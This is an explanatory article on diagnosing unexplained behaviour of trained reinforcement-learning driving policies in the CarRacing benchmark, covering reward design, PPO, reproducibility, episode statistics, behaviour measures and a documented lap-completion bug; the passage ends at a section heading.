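# Unexplained behaviour of trained driving policies in the CarRacing benchmark: causes and diagnosis

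## The CarRacing task and how a policy learns it

CarRacing is a small simulated driving task that researchers use to test reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The policy is a trained neural network that receives a top-down picture of a car on a race track on every frame and outputs three numbers that set the steering, gas and brake. Oleg Klimov wrote the task for OpenAI's Gym, a library of practice environments, and the Farama Foundation now maintains it in Gym's successor, Gymnasium.

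Trained policies sometimes behave oddly in CarRacing. In *Solving Car Racing with Proximal Policy Optimisation*, a developer's write-up, the car recovers from a slide, gets back onto the road and then drives the wrong way. The GitHub user AUnicyclingProgrammer reported in *"CarRacing-v3" Appears to Reset before Completing a Lap* that a car can continue into another lap after a full circuit back to the start. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), a car crossed to a fake lane beside the real one and drove there instead.

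Behaviour is "unexplained" here if it recurs and nobody can tell why from the three action numbers and the score. A log entry of steering −0.2, gas 0.4, brake 0 (made-up numbers) would look the same whether the road bends left, a grey patch in the grass resembles a road, or training never covered the situation. The score is no more helpful, since a car driving the wrong way over road it has already covered loses 0.1 points a frame, the same as a parked car.

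### The rules

The official documentation, Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, describes the task, and the simulator code that AUnicyclingProgrammer attached to the bug report adds details. The policy's observation is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels. The camera follows the car and turns with it, so the car always points up and stays halfway across the image, about a quarter of the way from the bottom. About ten segments of straight road fit in the image ahead of the car, according to a calculation from the source code. During the first second, the camera zooms in from a distant view, so the opening frames look different from the rest.

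The bottom eighth of the picture is a black dashboard. It shows the running score as a number, then bars for the car's speed, the rotation of its four wheels, its steering position and how fast it is turning. Most of this is hard to make out at this size, and *Solving Car Racing with Proximal Policy Optimisation* describes cropping out the dashboard before training.

Steering runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), while gas and brake each run from 0 to 1. A five-action variant offers these choices: do nothing, steer right, steer left, gas, brake. The code fixes their strengths at 0.6 for steering, 0.2 for gas and 0.8 for the brake. The policy can pick only one action per frame, so it cannot brake and steer together. A comment in the attached code reverses the left and right actions, which could mislead anyone reading a log of action numbers.

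Every episode, meaning one run of the simulator from reset to end, has a new closed track. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the track generator as placing twelve checkpoints around a circle, each at a random angle within its own twelfth of the circle and at a random distance from the centre. The code differs in that it fixes two neighbouring checkpoints further out. The car starts on the stretch between them and always sets off anticlockwise. The code links the checkpoints with a path that has a limited rate of turn, then cuts the path into short segments, or tiles. If the two ends of the loop do not meet, it discards the track and tries again. One number, the track seed, determines the resulting track.

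In the version of the car-physics file that Yujin Tang adapted from Gym, gas drives only the rear wheels, and a wheel on grass has 60% of the grip it has on the road. The front wheels take time to reach the angle that the policy commands. Each wheel also has a limit on its total force, so accelerating leaves less force for holding the car in a bend, which is why the official advice to human players is not to accelerate and turn at the same time.

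The reward on each frame is

reward = −0.1 + (1000 / N) × (number of tiles touched for the first time),

where N is the number of tiles on the track. If the car leaves the playfield, a large square around the track, that frame's reward is −100 instead and the episode ends. The official example is a car that touches every tile in 732 frames. The tiles pay 1000 points in total, the frames cost 0.1 × 732 = 73.2, and the score is 926.8.

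An episode terminates when the car has touched every tile or left the playfield. Otherwise, a time limit truncates it after 1000 steps, which is 20 seconds of driving at 50 frames a second. By convention, a policy solves the task if it averages above 900 over 100 episodes. Missing a single tile can put an episode below that mark. On a hypothetical track of 300 tiles, a car that never touches one of them cannot finish early, so it incurs the frame penalty for all 1000 frames and scores at most 996.7 − 100 = 896.7, however fast it drives.

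*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported the first known solution, which scored 906 ± 21. Scores have changed little since, because there is little room for improvement. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) used two trained policies as expert drivers, which averaged 897 ± 41 and 913 ± 26.

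### Learning from reward

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop in which all these policies train. A reset puts the car on a new track and returns the first picture. The policy then picks an action, and the simulator advances one step and returns a new picture and a reward. A training algorithm collects thousands of these steps and, without any examples of correct steering, adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

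What the algorithm tries to increase is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks each reward according to its distance in the future:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Petrazzini and Antonelo used γ = 0.99, a common choice. At one decision per frame, the reward for a tile one second ahead is weighted at 61%, for a tile two seconds ahead at 37%, and for a tile ten seconds ahead at less than 1%. Training therefore depends mostly on rewards in the next few seconds, although an episode can last twenty. The official score has no discount, so it is not quite the quantity the algorithm maximises.

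Raw returns are a noisy guide, since a good action on a hard track may still precede a poor result. Most methods therefore train a second network beside the policy, the critic, to predict the return still to come. The difference between what happened and what the critic predicted is an estimate of the action's advantage. For a single frame it is

δ = reward + γ × (prediction after) − (prediction before).

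As a made-up example, suppose the critic predicts 100 both before and after a frame in which the car touches a new tile on a 300-tile track. Then δ = 3.23 + 99 − 100 = 2.23. The frame went better than predicted, so the action becomes more likely. In practice, the estimate also adds the errors of later frames, giving less weight to frames further ahead.

The difference between termination and truncation also matters for the critic. No more reward follows a termination, so the algorithm sets the future value to zero. After a truncation it should use the critic's estimate, because only the time limit stopped the car. In a racing example from Towers and colleagues, a car can cross the finish line out of control without penalty if crossing it terminates the race. If a time limit truncates the race instead, training favours slower, safer driving, as though the race continued.

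*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Klimov and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind many CarRacing policies. In each round, the current policy drives for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm estimates an advantage A for each action, then makes several passes over the same batch to update the network. Repeated passes can change the policy too much, so PPO tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where ε is typically 0.2. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further in that round does not increase the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any such limit.

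PPO makes actions more likely when the results that follow are better than predicted. The update does not identify which feature of the picture made an action good, and this is much of the reason trained policies are hard to explain.

### From picture to action

The network is usually convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds wherever a certain local pattern appears, such as an edge between grey and green. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones and can respond to larger patterns, such as a bend. Fully connected layers then turn the result into an action. In Petrazzini and Antonelo's design, three convolutional layers feed a layer of 512 units, from which one branch leads to the action and another to the critic's prediction. The policy's output is a probability distribution over actions, and during training the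 policy tries new actions by sampling from it at random.

A single frame without the dashboard doesn't show the car's speed. This makes the task partially observable, meaning that the observation leaves out something the right action depends on. The usual remedy is frame stacking. Petrazzini and Antonelo convert each frame to greyscale, shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels and supply it with the previous three, so that motion appears as differences between the frames. However, four consecutive frames span only 0.06 seconds, and the stack contains nothing older.

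The alternative to stacking frames is a recurrent network, which keeps a set of numbers called its hidden state. On each frame it computes a new state from the old one and the current picture, so information from earlier frames can persist for as long as the network's weights allow. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* uses recurrence instead of stacking because the useful stretch of time differs from task to task, and its network has only 16 recurrent units.

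The best-known evidence that memory helps in CarRacing comes from Ha and Schmidhuber. Their controller, which saw only a compressed version of the current picture, wobbled and missed sharp corners, scoring 632 ± 251; a larger controller reached 788 ± 141. With the hidden state of a recurrent network as well, the smaller controller drove steadily and scored 906 ± 21. Ha and Schmidhuber had trained the recurrent network to predict the next picture, and they credited that prediction for the improvement. Later work casts doubt on this explanation. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) cites a re-test in which leaving that network untrained changed performance by only about 1%. In the paper's own experiments, recurrent networks with random, frozen weights matched trained ones on most of a wide range of tasks. Much of the improvement seems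 to come from having a running trace of the past, whether or not the network has learned what to keep.

Giving a policy past observations does not guarantee that it uses them. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) compares PPO agents that received the last 32 observations with agents that received only the current one, on a problem far simpler than driving. After ten million steps the two groups were indistinguishable, although the longer input contained the missing information. The paper also found that the benefit of stacking varied with the implementation, so this result is not a general rule. Another weakness of stacking is that it keeps the latest frames regardless of their content. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) addresses this by training agents to choose which observations to retain.

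### Where a cause can lie

An odd behaviour can come from the simulator, the reward, the information and experience the policy had, or the learned network.

The simulator may not work the way its users believe. For example, the extra lap happens because a setting that should count a nearly complete lap as finished never takes effect. The reward may also encourage the odd behaviour, or fail to discourage it. CarRacing's reward formula doesn't account for direction, smoothness or staying in lane, and developers often change it before training.

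Information means the input the network receives, and experience means the situations included in training. *APC-RL* (2026) replaces the picture with numbers taken directly from the simulator: the distances to both road edges, the angle between car and road, forward and sideways speed, the rate of turn, and the positions of the next five points along the centre line. A policy that works from pixels has to work out equivalents of these from the picture, or rely on features that merely correlate with them on the training tracks.

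The network is the remaining possible cause. Two training runs with the same simulator, reward and input can still produce different policies, because the initial weights and the random choices made during training differ. The explanation for a policy's behaviour then has to come from what its weights compute. The PPO baseline in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* has 445,955 weights.

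Several causes can act at once. An extra lap happens only when the policy misses a tile because of how it takes corners and the simulator keeps the episode open. The policy also learns from its own driving, so a reward that favours speed changes which skids and recoveries it practises.

*Autonomous Car with PPO*, a personal blog and therefore weak evidence, gives an example of this from an ordinary project. When the car would not move, the author traced the problem to how the network's weights were initialised, but did not find out why that mattered. When the car only accelerated, the author traced the problem to too much experience gathered off the track. To stop the car drifting off in sharp turns, the author capped the reward for each step and limited the gas to 0.7. The drifting improved, but because both changes were made together, it is unclear which was responsible.

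## Reproducing the behaviour and measuring it

The drifting car's developer would have needed to reproduce the drift on demand and measure its severity to find out which of two changes fixed it. An investigator should be able to do both before looking for causes, because most later tests consist of changing one thing and checking whether the measurement changes.

### Replaying one episode

An exact replay requires the track seed, the versions of the simulator and other software packages, the network's weights, and the preprocessing (every crop, resize and frame stack applied to the simulator's image before it reaches the network). It also requires knowing whether the policy sampled its actions or took the mean of its action distribution and, if it sampled, the random seed it used.

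A track is hard to reproduce if the environment was reset without a new seed. According to *Env*, the Farama Foundation's reference page for Gymnasium's environments, such a reset lets the random number generator continue but leaves the stored seed unchanged. After forty episodes, the stored seed is still the one that produced the first track. The page recommends seeding once and never again, which suits training, but for diagnosis it is simpler to pass a new seed at every reset and record it.

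Package versions matter because the rules for finishing a lap have changed. According to the Farama Foundation's version history, version 1 of CarRacing introduced new logic for completing a lap, and since version 3 a finished lap has counted as a termination instead of a truncation. An old policy's episodes can therefore end differently even if its driving hasn't changed.

Matching seeds and versions may not be enough to reproduce a run. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) says that this widely used neural network library is not guaranteed to give identical results across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. One cause is an optional feature that times several ways of computing a convolution and keeps the fastest, which can vary from run to run. Users can turn this feature off and request deterministic calculations, though these are often slower. Small numerical differences can grow in CarRacing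 because each action changes the next image the policy receives. A car at the limit of its grip might hold the road in one replay and spin in another.

Replaying the episode twice helps. The first time, the investigator feeds the recorded actions into the simulator without the network. If the car takes a different path, the problem is in the seed, the simulator or the machine. The second time, the network chooses the actions. If the car's path differs only in this replay, the cause is probably the weights, the preprocessing, the sampling or the numerical library.

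### How many episodes to run

A successful replay proves only that the behaviour can happen. To learn how often it happens, the investigator runs the policy on many new tracks and counts the occurrences.

Counting with a written rule is better than counting by eye. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a robot arm that learned from human demonstrations, checked its operator's notes against recordings and found contradictions in 27 of 1,340 episodes, or 2%. Errors at that rate could obscure a behaviour that also occurs in 2% of episodes. To identify episodes in which the arm failed to start, the study counted the arm as started if a joint moved at least 60°. The movement was at most 47° in episodes below the threshold and at least 108° in those above it, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. A similar rule could count a car as driving the wrong way if it passes tiles in reverse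 order for a full second.

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.02, it takes 149 episodes to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it.

The same arithmetic shows what a clean record is worth. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. With no events in n trials, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is

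1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 episodes this is 0.0295, so a behaviour that never appeared could still occur in about 3% of episodes. The table applies both formulas to CarRacing.

| Episodes run | Chance of seeing a 2% behaviour at least once | Highest rate still plausible if it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 149 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

The conventional 100-episode test would therefore miss a behaviour that occurs in 2% of episodes about one time in eight. Running 149 episodes takes at most 50 minutes of simulated driving, but each episode needs to be on a different track. A policy that always takes its mean action will do much the same thing each time on the same track, so 149 repeats of one track are closer to one observation than to 149.

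Seeing a behaviour once or twice is not enough to estimate its rate precisely. If it appeared in 3 of 150 episodes, for example, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate would run from 0.7% to 5.7%. A drop to 1 in the next 150 episodes after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair worked. This is a good reason to look for a measure that uses more of the data than a yes or no per episode.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

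Most methods for explaining policies are not designed to explain recurring behaviours. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews over 250 papers and sorts the methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of steps or one action. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, argue that a pattern of action falls between these. Their example is a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Any single choice of that song may be fine and need no explanation, even though the habit is odd.

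A behaviour measure has been defined as any function m that assigns a number m(π) to a policy π, with a larger number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The definition is based on four properties of behaviour. Take pressing the gas in sharp bends as an example. This behaviour is action-based, meaning it is something the policy tends to do. It is recurring, so pressing the gas in one bend of one episode is not enough. It is graded, since a policy can press the gas lightly or hard, and in few bends or many. It is also scoped, so straights and steering are irrelevant.

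The measure depends only on the policy's actions. It can cover the steering that turns the car round after a spin, but not the car driving the wrong way, which is an outcome. An investigator therefore needs both a count of how often the outcome happens and a measure of the actions suspected of producing it.

In practice, Rachum and colleagues calculate m(π) by averaging some function of the policy's output over a fixed set of observations. For CarRacing, this means saving a few hundred pictures and running the network on them without driving. Two policies can then be compared on the same pictures, without noise from luck on the track. The calculation can also be differentiable, which makes it possible to use calculus to find how a small change in any weight affects m(π). Methods for tracing behaviour to training data rely on this.

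One of their examples is a measure of jerkiness for robots:

m(π) = average of ‖μ(o′) − μ(o)‖² over pairs of consecutive observations (o, o′),

where μ(o) is the policy's mean action for observation o, and the double bars give the length of the difference between the two actions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that steering goes from −0.3 to +0.3 between two frames while the pedals stay the same. That pair contributes 0.6² = 0.36. Steering that changes by 0.02 contributes 0.0004, so squaring gives abrupt reversals far more weight than gradual corrections. To study zigzagging in CarRacing, it makes sense to keep only the steering component and only pictures of straight road, because otherwise pedal changes and ordinary cornering count as jerkiness. The formula also misses any shaking that comes from sampling actions at random, since it uses the mean.

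A measure for gas on sharp bends could look like this (the example is hypothetical):

m_gas(π) = average of g(o) over all o in D_sharp,

where g(o) is the policy's mean gas command and D_sharp is a saved set of pictures taken on the road just before or in a sharp bend. The simulator's source code stores a heading for every tile, so a script can select these pictures by a rule, for instance that the road turns by more than 40° over the next ten tiles. If the policy's gas commands on four such pictures are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.5, then m_gas is 0.3.

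Whether 0.3 is high depends on the comparison. Rachum and colleagues build the comparison into the measure, following research on how people explain things. Their illustration is a barn fire. "Because there was oxygen" is a true answer to why the barn burned and a useless one, since the neighbours' barns had oxygen too. A useful answer names something that was present in this case and absent from the other. They write the contrast in two ways:

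m(π) = π(a | o_P) − π(a | o_Q) compares the probability of one action in two situations;

m(π) = π(a_P | o) − π(a_Q | o) compares two actions in one situation.

For the gas example, the contrast between situations would be average gas on sharp bends minus average gas on straights. Suppose two policies both average 0.45 on bends, but one averages 0.50 on straights and the other 0.90. The differences are −0.05 and −0.45, so the first policy hardly reacts to bends, while the second eases off from a much higher level on straights. Both have the same m_gas, though they probably need different explanations.

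The contrast between actions is a measure for studying why the policy accelerates rather than brakes. In the five-action variant, it is the probability of gas minus the probability of brake, averaged over D_sharp. In the standard version, it is mean gas minus mean brake.

### A training run on a simulated highway

Rachum and colleagues demonstrate a measure on HighJax, their version of a highway simulator in which a car shares four lanes with fifty others. The policy can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It loses 1 point for a collision, which also ends the episode, and gains up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right.

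They trained one policy with PPO and followed it over time. In the first million steps, it learned to slow down and stick to the rightmost lane, and survival rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps it kept right more consistently, and survival reached 0.85. Then it learned to speed up, and collisions increased. To measure the behaviour behind the collisions, they hand-picked six observations in which moving left, moving right or speeding up had led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the policy's probability of taking the fatal action in each.

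Rachum and colleagues think the reward for speed outweighed the loss from extra crashes. This is plausible because, by the reward formula, three steps at top speed earn 1.2 points more than three at the lowest speed, and that difference is larger than the crash penalty. However, a crash also loses any reward the car would have earned in the rest of the episode. They inferred their explanation from the training curves of one run, and do not report testing it by training another policy with a smaller reward for speed.

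The paper describes how three existing explanation methods could take m(π) as their target, but it implements none and leaves that work to others. It therefore offers a way to pose the question precisely, but no evidence yet that this leads to better answers.

They also admit that choosing the observations can be very difficult. One policy may pull out to overtake 20 metres behind the next car and another at 10 metres, so a measure built from pictures at 20 metres would miss the second policy's overtaking. A policy can also output nonsense on observations it never encounters in its own driving. A manoeuvre like overtaking takes several actions at different times, which a simple average does not capture.

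The second problem is likely in CarRacing. If D_sharp comes from a fast policy, many of its pictures show a car entering a bend faster than a cautious policy ever would, and the cautious policy's gas commands there mean little. One precaution is to collect pictures from several policies and calculate the measure on each policy's own driving as well. If the two results differ, the choice of pictures is affecting the measurement.

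### One run's quirk or a property of the task

A behaviour that recurs across tracks may still be peculiar to one trained network. One can check by training another network with only the training seed changed.

Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing CarRacing-v0*, a page for a downloadable policy, lists three such runs on the original version of the task. They averaged 558, 623 and 464 points, with standard deviations of 267, 229 and 293 between episodes. Each average comes from only 16 episodes, so its standard error is roughly 57 to 73 points. The best and worst runs differ by 159 points, about 1.7 times the standard error of that difference, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. The scores therefore cannot establish that the three policies differ, and they don't show whether the policies share an oddity.

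The developer published the second of three runs because it had the highest average minus spread. Someone who downloads only that run cannot tell whether the other two behave the same way. The page gives the exact version of the training code, so readers can train more runs, but it also includes a warning that different hardware will give different results.

A fair comparison tests every policy on the same tracks. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate random number generators for the learner and the environment. If the two share a generator, networks of different sizes draw different numbers of random values at initialisation, so they face different environments even with the same seed. With separate generators, the investigator can compare policies track by track, and differences in track difficulty largely cancel out.

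*SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, recommends training with at least five seeds and found no discussion of multiple training runs in 38 of 66 papers. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, measured how much extra seeds reduce uncertainty by training with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval around the mean score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to have similar scores but the next 17 gave different results, so a narrow interval from three seeds can be misleading.

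Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many training seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning applied to language models, estimates that 16 seeds per condition can establish a gain of 5 percentage points, while a gain of 2 points takes about a hundred. These figures depend on how much scores vary between training runs in that setting, so CarRacing would need its own estimate. Running more test episodes cannot replace training more seeds, because it only measures the same few networks more precisely.

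Carter and Woolson's formula applies to training runs as well as episodes when an unusual behaviour is either present or absent. If five new runs all lack the behaviour, up to 45% of runs could still have it. If all five show it, the rate is probably at least 55%. Five seeds can therefore distinguish a rare behaviour from a nearly universal one, but not much more. Even a universal behaviour can't be attributed to the simulator alone, because the runs also share a reward, a network design and a training algorithm.

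The robot-arm study shows how a single training run can distort a result. Diffusion Policy, one of its training methods, seemed to get worse with more data, succeeding in 25 of 50 episodes after training on 50 demonstrations but in only 6 of 30 after training on 100. Most of the drop came from one training seed, which failed all 20 of its episodes. The other seed succeeded in 6 of 10.

Finding the same behaviour across seeds does not show that it has the same cause in each policy. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that policies can visit the same states and choose the same actions while relying on different features of the input. Five CarRacing policies that all accelerate into bends may therefore be responding to different features.

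### Provoking rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs only 2% of the time, it is often quicker to start the car in a situation likely to trigger it than to wait for it to appear. CarRacing always starts the car at rest in the centre of the road, so in ordinary evaluation the car is sideways or half off the road only if the policy drives it there.

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, present REACT, a method that automates the search for starting positions that reveal a policy's behaviour. REACT encodes each position as a string of bits and begins with ten random ones. It runs the policy from each position and scores the resulting path by how much it differs from the other paths, how much ground it covers and how confident the policy was in its actions. It then creates new positions by swapping parts of the high scorers'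 strings or flipping single bits, and drops the lowest scorers. After 40 rounds, the ten remaining positions give the investigator a varied set of episodes to watch.

They tested it on two small grid worlds and a simulated robot arm, and compared it with random starts. Their main measure, which they call fidelity, is higher when the returns from the chosen starts are more spread out.

| Task and amount of training | REACT | Random starts |
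|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, 35,000 steps | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Grid with holes, 150,000 steps | 2.13 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 steps | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 steps | 0.14 | 0.17 |

REACT did well on policies early in training, but it did no better than random starts on the fully trained arm, which succeeded from almost anywhere. In the empty grid, REACT also found starts where the policy stood still, and random search sometimes missed these. None of these tasks involves driving, and a wide spread of returns is only a rough sign that the episodes are informative. For a well-trained CarRacing policy, random or evenly spaced starts are a sensible first attempt, with an evolutionary search as a fallback.

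To investigate why the car drives the wrong way after a spin, an experimenter could place it on the road at 36 headings, 10° apart, on each of ten tracks and record which way it sets off. If the policy follows whatever road is ahead of the car, the share of wrong-way departures should jump once the car starts more than about 90° from the correct direction. If the policy instead tends to turn left, that share should differ between headings to the left and to the right of the correct direction.

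CarRacing's reset function has no option for starting the car at a chosen position, so the investigator has to move it in code. It is best to do this after the opening zoom has finished and then refill the frame stack with frames from the new position, because otherwise the network receives a jump that never occurs in real driving. A rate measured from artificial starts doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs naturally. If the policy never gets into such a position by itself, the experiment may have created a new behaviour instead of reproducing the original one.

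### When to accept an explanation

An explanation is worth accepting if it correctly predicts new cases, if intervening on the supposed cause changes the behaviour measure, and if rival causes fail the same test. For example, a policy might apply gas on sharp bends because it cannot detect the car's speed. If so, its gas commands on the same bend should be similar at high and low speed, and m_gas should fall when a policy is retrained with speed as an extra input. If instead the reward favours taking bends fast, the extra input should change m_gas little and a different reward should change it a lot. The investigator should write down the predictions, and how large a change would count, before running any tests.

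*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* reports a test of this kind. Robot arms controlled by Diffusion Policy failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes. The commands stayed close to the starting position, which suggested that the fault lay in the policy rather than the motors. The suspected cause was the idle moment at the beginning of each human demonstration, from which the policy could have learned to stay still at the start. After the researchers cut out the idle moments and retrained the policy, the arms failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes.

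They also tested two other explanations. The first was that the equipment had changed between the two rounds of testing. To check this, they retrained a policy on the uncut demonstrations and ran it alongside the new policies. It failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes, which ruled out an equipment change as the explanation. The second was lighting, since the tests took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. Brighter light raised the number of starts from 2 in 50 to 16 in 50, so lighting contributed, but much less than the idle moments did.

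The explanation predicted new cases less well. Two other Diffusion Policy models, also retrained on uncut demonstrations, started driving in most of their episodes. Policies trained on the same demonstrations with two other methods, ACT and π0.5, started driving in all 610 episodes. The idle moments were a cause of the freezing in Diffusion Policy, but something about the training method must also have mattered.

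## Checking the simulator and the software first

Software faults are worth ruling out early because they are easy to test for and can make a sound policy seem erratic. CarRacing has a documented fault of this kind in the code that checks whether a lap is over.

### A lap that does not end

An episode should end when the car returns to the start after touching more than the share of tiles set by lap_complete_percent, which is 95% by default. On a 300-tile track, a car could miss up to 14 tiles and still finish.

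AUnicyclingProgrammer trained a policy with PPO for 2.5 million steps and found that the setting had no effect. Even at 50%, episodes ended in truncation unless the car had touched every tile. The user first suspected that the simulator reset the car about two tiles before the start line. The attached code doesn't support this, because CarRacing itself never sets the truncation flag in that version. The flag must have come from the 1000-step limit.

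In a second, more informative test, the user drove the car by keyboard with no time limit, left the road to skip at least one tile, and then completed the lap normally. The race continued past the start line and ended only after the car had crossed the skipped tiles. No policy was involved, so the simulator must have caused the extra lap.

The cause is in the code that runs when a wheel touches a tile. If the car has touched the tile before, nothing happens. If the tile is new, the simulator pays the reward, adds one to the count, and ends the lap if

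tile number = 0 and (tiles touched / N) > lap_complete_percent.

The car starts on tile 0. The reset function runs the physics for one frame before the policy acts, so the car touches tile 0 when it has covered less than 1% of the track, and the check fails. When the car comes back after a full lap, tile 0 is no longer new, so the check does not run.

By the same logic, setting lap_complete_percent to 0 should end every episode after the first action, which is an easy way to test the explanation. The code also implies that any first action earns the reward for the start tile.

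The Farama Foundation confirms the diagnosis in its official documentation as of December 2026, explaining that the car has already visited the start tile when the episode begins, so the check never triggers. In July 2026, the stable documentation still described the setting as if it worked.

On a hypothetical 300-tile track, a car that misses one tile and reaches the start at frame 700 has 996.7 − 70 = 926.7 points. A working check would end the episode there, but instead the episode continues and the car keeps losing 0.1 points a frame. If it finds the missing tile at frame 850, it finishes with 915 points. If it never finds the tile, it has 896.7 points at frame 1000.

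During a second lap, the car is still on a road and the episode is still running, so the policy keeps driving as it was trained to. A strange second lap is therefore not evidence that something is wrong with the policy. This doesn't explain why the car missed a tile, but a log of missed tiles would show whether this tends to happen at a certain kind of bend.

### The proposed fix

AUnicyclingProgrammer tried a quick fix that runs the check on tiles in the last 1% of the lap instead of on tile 0. On a 300-tile track, those are the last two tiles, so the fix would fail if the car missed both.

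VincenzoPalma (2025) submitted a fix to Gymnasium in *Add termination condition based on percentage of visited tiles for Car Racing*. A maintainer asked for training curves from the old and new versions to check that the change did not break anything. All the comparisons used PPO and 500,000 training steps.

The first pair of runs used the 75% setting. Average rewards were negative in both versions, so neither policy had learned to drive well, though the fixed version looked better. VincenzoPalma then switched to tuned training settings, which improved the results a lot. In the March 2025 runs, the old version scored higher at 25% and 50%, and about the same at 75%. In later runs, VincenzoPalma found the fixed version slightly better at 25%, 50% and 75%, but not at 90%.

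These curves are weak evidence because the two sets of runs gave conflicting results, the training was a fifth as long as AUnicyclingProgrammer's, and VincenzoPalma reports no repeats with other training seeds. The fix also changes the scoring. For the same first lap, the car in the example above would get 926.7 points in the fixed version and as little as 896.7 in the old one. At 25%, the fixed version can instead give the lower score, because it can end the episode while most of the tiles are still unclaimed. Testing every policy in both versions would show how much of a difference in score comes from the driving and how much from the scoring change.

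AUnicyclingProgrammer argued that the old behaviour might be better for training, because the car gets to practise for the whole time limit. That is plausible, but the setting still doesn't work, which one lap with a deliberately missed tile is enough to show.

The fix does not seem to have been adopted. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) list no such change up to version 1.3.0 (April 2026), and the December documentation still describes the check as not triggering. It is safest to assume that any installed copy has the defect. Repairing it can raise scores, so a repair is worth mentioning when reporting them.

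The user's own code also had a fault. In May 2025, AUnicyclingProgrammer saw odd resets in other environments and began to suspect Gymnasium as a whole, but then traced those resets to a typo in the test script.

### What changed between versions

Other parts of CarRacing besides the lap rules have also changed over the years. The table combines the Gymnasium notes with Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* (2022).

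| Release | Change that affects CarRacing |
|---|---|
| Gym 0.22, February 2022 | Large bug fixes, a new random number generator and a new drawing library |
| Gym 0.24, May 2022 (v1) | New lap logic and optional random colours; kerbs on sharp bends, wrongly black before, become red and white |
| Gym 0.25, July 2022 (v2) | Finishing a lap counts as truncation |
| Gym 0.26.1, September 2022 | Corrected wheel colours |
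| Gymnasium 1.0, October 2024 (v3) | Finishing a lap counts as termination |
| Gymnasium 1.1, February 2025 | Repair to the five-action variant |
| Gymnasium 1.2.3, December 2025 | Different package for Box2D, the physics engine |
| Gymnasium 1.3, April 2026 | Different package for drawing, intended to give the same pictures |

The last three changes did not come with a new CarRacing version, so "CarRacing-v3" alone doesn't identify the software. Because Gym 0.22 introduced a new random number generator, a track seed from an older release should now produce a different track. To compare driving on the same track before and after that change, an investigator has to save the track itself.

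Many simulator updates do not affect results. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compared 350 pairs of releases and found that all 275 pairs for simple control tasks gave bit-for-bit identical results. The other 75 pairs were for tasks using the MuJoCo physics engine. The paper did not test CarRacing, so its releases need to be compared separately.

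### Swapped labels and the opening zoom

The documentation for CarRacing-v2 listed action 1 of the five-action variant as steering left and action 2 as steering right, but the code does the opposite. The simulator reverses the sign of a standard steering command before passing it to the car, so the car turns left when it receives a positive number. Action 1 passes −0.6 to the car, which turns it right. The current documentation has the correct labels.

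This error does not affect training, because the network learns from the effects of each action and does not use its label. But in a log read with the old labels, a policy that steers correctly through every bend seems to steer the wrong way, and a tendency to turn left after a spin looks like a tendency to turn right.

The opening zoom can cause odd actions at the start of an episode. According to the source code, the scale of the picture during the first second is

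zoom = 0.6 × (1 − t) + 16.2 × t,

where t is the time in seconds. The scale grows 27-fold over 50 frames. The policy's first picture comes at t = 0.02, so what it actually sees grows about 18-fold. In that first picture the road is about one pixel wide, compared with about 21 pixels once the zoom has finished.

A policy that swerves in the first second may be unable to see the road because the camera is still zooming in. The problem could be worse if the training code held the car still until the zoom finished and the test code does not, because the policy would then have to act on images it never had to act on in training. Holding the car still lowers the score by about 5 points.

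### Mismatched preprocessing

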